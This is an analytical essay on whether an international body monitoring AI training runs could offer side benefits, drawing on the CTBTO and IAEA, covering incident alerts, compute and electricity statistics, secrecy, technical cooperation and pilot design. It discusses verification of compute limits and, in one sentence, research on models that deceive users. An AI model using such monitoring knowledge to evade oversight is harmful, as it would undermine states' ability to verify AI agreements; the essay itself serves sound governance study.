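Alerts about AI incidents and misuse would be the closest equivalent to tsunami warnings. Countries with few computer security specialists would gain most from hearing early that criminals were using a model to attack banks, or that someone had stolen a model. But a body that monitors large training runs would rarely detect such events. Misuse usually takes place after training, and the best evidence is in the developer's records of what users asked for. Cloud data might show a surge in one customer's activity, but to learn its purpose, the body would need to read users' requests, which is far more intrusive than measuring computation.

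Developers and national security agencies can issue such warnings themselves, and they often have the evidence first. The body could still help by passing warnings between governments that do not share intelligence. However, an alert may embarrass the company or country where the incident began, giving it a reason to withhold data, as a country may after a nuclear accident.

Test results would help governments that have no laboratory able to examine advanced models. A health ministry could use them to decide whether hospitals should rely on a particular model. Whether monitoring would produce test results depends on the agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Monitors would check that amount without needing to test the finished model. An agreement that restricted what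 models can do would require tests, and the monitoring body could then share the conclusions. It would have to be careful with the details, since a full report on a dangerous ability could help someone use it.

Some governments can get AI safety test results without a new monitoring body. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) reports that Australia has an agreement with the AI company Anthropic for joint safety evaluations, carried out with institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. Countries without such arrangements depend largely on what developers publish, so they would gain more from a new body.

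The most reliable side benefit of AI monitoring would be statistics on computing and electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's practice of checking that a state's declarations are correct and complete. Checking completeness for AI would require something close to an inventory of the world's large computing centres. Electricity planners could use this inventory to forecast demand, and governments could compare their computing capacity with that of other countries. A government can already demand these figures from data centres on its own territory but not from those abroad, so the main gain would be a consistent international data series.

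Even published totals can reveal how much power individual operators use. Suppose a country has two operators, using 500 and 300 megawatts, and the body publishes the total, 800. Each operator can subtract its own use and learn its rival's exactly. With three operators using 500, 200 and 100 megawatts, the largest learns only that the other two use 300 between them. But if the total rises by 150 megawatts in a month when just one operator opened a new building, everyone can estimate the building's size. The body could publish only yearly or regional totals, which would be safer but less useful to planners.

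An AI monitoring body's data would mostly help safety researchers who study monitoring itself. The Lowy Institute cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computation. Readings from many working data centres would let researchers improve such methods, much as outside scientists improved the CTBTO's event detection with NET-VISA. Researchers who study why a model deceives its users need access to the model, which power readings and chip records do not provide. They can already download some models or arrange access to others with a company.

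A fifth possible side benefit is expertise and tools. Australia hosts 21 facilities of the test-ban network, and the Lowy Institute argues that this has brought "a dividend in technical capability and political standing", though it does not measure either. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that all countries gain when verification technology becomes standard, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic monitoring together in 1988. A tool that proves what a chip has computed could also let a hospital check how a cloud company handles its patients' records. This may be the most promising of the five benefits, because the body could share the tool without releasing monitoring data.

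To offer expertise, the body would need good staff, who would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI body might struggle to keep staff as skilled as the CTBTO specialists who helped Argentina look for the San Juan.

### Why seismic data are easier to share

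Most of what a seismometer records is natural, and an earthquake recording reveals little about the country that hosts the station. Earthquakes also happen often enough that governments regularly see the network's value.

AI monitoring data would describe what companies and armed forces were doing. Daley points out that someone checking a training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. States have refused verification to protect less sensitive information. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed method for checking the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. The paper predicts that governments will accept only as much openness as the danger seems to justify. A government that accepts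 monitoring to prevent a catastrophe may well refuse it if the data would also go to foreign energy planners.

Daley's answer to the secrecy problem is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the monitored party check what the system has collected and kept. This would make monitoring easier to accept, but it would also remove most of the data that could have other uses. Suppose 1,000 data centres each sent one yes-or-no answer a week on whether they had stayed within the limit. The body would receive 52,000 bits a year. A seismometer that takes 40 readings a second in each of three directions, at 24 bits a reading, produces that much in about 18 seconds. Seismologists can find signals in its recordings that nobody was looking for when it was installed, but the data centres' answers would be of little use except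 for checking the limit.

Delaying the release of data might help a little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. A company's training schedule from three years ago may therefore no longer be sensitive. But Daley warns that governments will also consider what future AI systems could infer from stored data, which makes even old records harder to release.

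Access to AI monitoring data might also be less equal than under the test-ban treaty, where every signatory can get the same recordings. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the technical body pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, so that each could check compliance for itself. The draft also requires the protection of commercial secrets, but a third country that hosts data centres would still be supplying information to two competitors, and would probably want something substantial in return.

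### Technical cooperation at the IAEA

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the best-known example of benefits that accompany inspections. It pays for training, expert advice and equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, pest control and groundwater management. Inspections do not produce these benefits themselves, so the programme has to fund them.

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme had €135.4 million available in 2024, roughly as much as the CTBTO's annual budget, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Most of it came from a voluntary fund with a target of €96 million, and members paid 95 per cent of that target. Of 177 members, 111 paid their share in full and 50 paid nothing. In 2025 payments reached 99.6 per cent of the target, according to a statement on behalf of the G-77 and China (2026), a large group of developing countries.

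A high payment rate does not show that the recipients support the IAEA, because rich countries provide most of the money and seldom apply for projects. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* reports that states which do not pay their share are likely to receive less help. The CTBTO's data rules include no such incentive to pay. Even so, Chile paid nothing to the fund in 2024, although every country in Latin America received help from the programme in the period the paper covers, 2004 to 2012. Chile also paid the CTBTO nothing for 2025, so its failure to pay probably has little to do with what either organisation offers.

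Rich and poor members see the programme differently. Getmansky writes that developed countries regard it as something they give in exchange for inspections, while developing countries regard it as development aid. Ford (2018), a US assistant secretary of state, presented it in the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* as a benefit that the developing world gets from the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. The G-77 and China go further and call the transfer of nuclear technology the IAEA's "main statutory function". They complain that the programme's resources have not kept up with the number of countries it serves, especially compared with funding for the agency's other work. They also insist that nuclear security must not be a condition for help.

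India's ambassador delivered part of that statement. India belongs to the IAEA and can apply for its help, but has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which other states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Access to the programme therefore depends more directly on joining the agency than on making that promise, much as states get access to the CTBTO's data by signing the test-ban treaty, whether or not they ratify it.

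Getmansky did find signs of an exchange. Countries whose policies differed from those of the United States were more likely to receive help after accepting tougher inspections under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, but countries closer to the United States were not. In 2006 the IAEA refused Iran safety-related help for a research reactor because of concerns about weapons. Iran agreed to apply the protocol as part of its 2015 nuclear deal and then asked for the help to resume. The help averaged only about $400,000 per country a year, which seems too little to change the policy of a government with strong reasons to refuse inspections.

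### When the benefit adds to the danger

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the programme's projects since 1972 and found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, both of which can supply material for a bomb. Brown and Kaplow argue that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper. Another possible explanation is that governments already considering weapons were more likely to ask for this help. Data on requests could help distinguish between these explanations, but Getmansky notes that the public records cover only the projects the IAEA funded.

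Getmansky's own results are somewhat reassuring because they suggest that accepting tougher inspections helps some states obtain aid, though they do not show what those states later did with the aid. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Miller's explanation is that a power programme draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. This only indirectly answers Brown and Kaplow, since most technical cooperation does not involve power stations. But the argument about sanctions could apply to AI. If a country's hospitals and universities depended on shared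 computers, its government would risk losing access to the computers by breaking the agreement.

The danger that Brown and Kaplow describe would be greater with shared computing power. The IAEA can give a country a radiotherapy machine without helping it enrich uranium. But, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the same cluster of AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Access to a finished model on someone else's computers would be safer, because the provider could refuse dangerous requests and cut off a user. Misuse of AI may also be harder to prove than misuse of nuclear technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, but that AI capabilities leave no such physical evidence.

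### Should designers build benefits in?

The argument for offering side benefits is strongest for countries that have data centres but no leading AI developer. Their governments would bear some of the costs of monitoring and might see the agreement as a matter for Washington and Beijing. Daley's deal would need their cooperation because they host chips and cloud services that a developer could use to avoid the limits. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* describes how some governments in the Global South distanced themselves from the IAEA as it came to be seen mainly as a "nuclear watchdog". An AI body that offered them only inspections could have the same problem from the start.

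Side benefits would do much less to persuade the United States or China, which have their own laboratories, statistics and computing power. Their main reason to join would be to get warnings about each other, and Daley thinks even this would not attract a country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance. If either stayed out, the agreement would not achieve its main purpose, even with a hundred satisfied smaller members.

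Taking on a second task could also weaken the body's monitoring. Roberts reports in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that conflicting goals within the IAEA sometimes slow the adoption of new inspection tools, and that nobody has settled whether promoting nuclear power, preventing its military use or improving safety should come first. Members that value the aid, such as the G-77 and China, demand a larger share of the resources for it. A separate organisation could hand out computing time and model access, which would make the inspectorate's budget easier to protect because it would not also have to pay for aid. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that combine functions from different international bodies.

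By-products from published tools or coarse statistics are probably worth planning for, because they cost little and expose few secrets. Collecting extra data in the hope that they will prove useful would be a mistake. Each additional measurement gives governments and companies another reason to refuse monitoring, and they have to decide before they know whether the by-product will be useful.

### What an early pilot could measure

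Governments can start testing these ideas without a treaty. The Lowy Institute proposes that Australia, which has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, support voluntary pilots in which data centres install monitoring equipment and give researchers access. Daley recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists jointly test what monitoring systems can detect and what information they leak. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test-ban network. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing.

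A pilot could test a by-product in the same way. For example, before publishing monthly electricity figures, the organisers could ask specialists to work out from them when each company had trained a model. If the specialists succeeded, the organisers could try quarterly figures or figures for larger regions. They could also ask electricity planners to make forecasts with and without the figures, then compare the errors. If the figures did not improve any forecast, they would give a ministry little reason to defend the body.

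The effect on consent is harder to measure but more important. The organisers could invite data centres to join under one of two contracts, chosen at random. Under one, only the monitors would see the data. Under the other, the organisers would also publish statistics. If fewer operators accepted the second contract, the difference would show what the by-product cost in cooperation. The number of operators needed in each group is approximately

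*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that accept each contract. The factor 7.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To detect a fall from 60 to 45 per cent, the pilot would need about 170 operators in each group. If all 160 Australian data centres took part, with 80 in each group, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 22 percentage points. Many centres also share an owner who would decide for all of them, so the real number of independent decisions would be smaller. A useful trial would need several countries.

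Company decisions would not show how governments would behave, and there are too few governments for a trial of this size. The organisers could at least record which governments paid for the pilot and kept supplying data before any benefits began, and follow the same governments afterwards. They could also introduce the benefits a year earlier in some countries than in others and compare the two groups.
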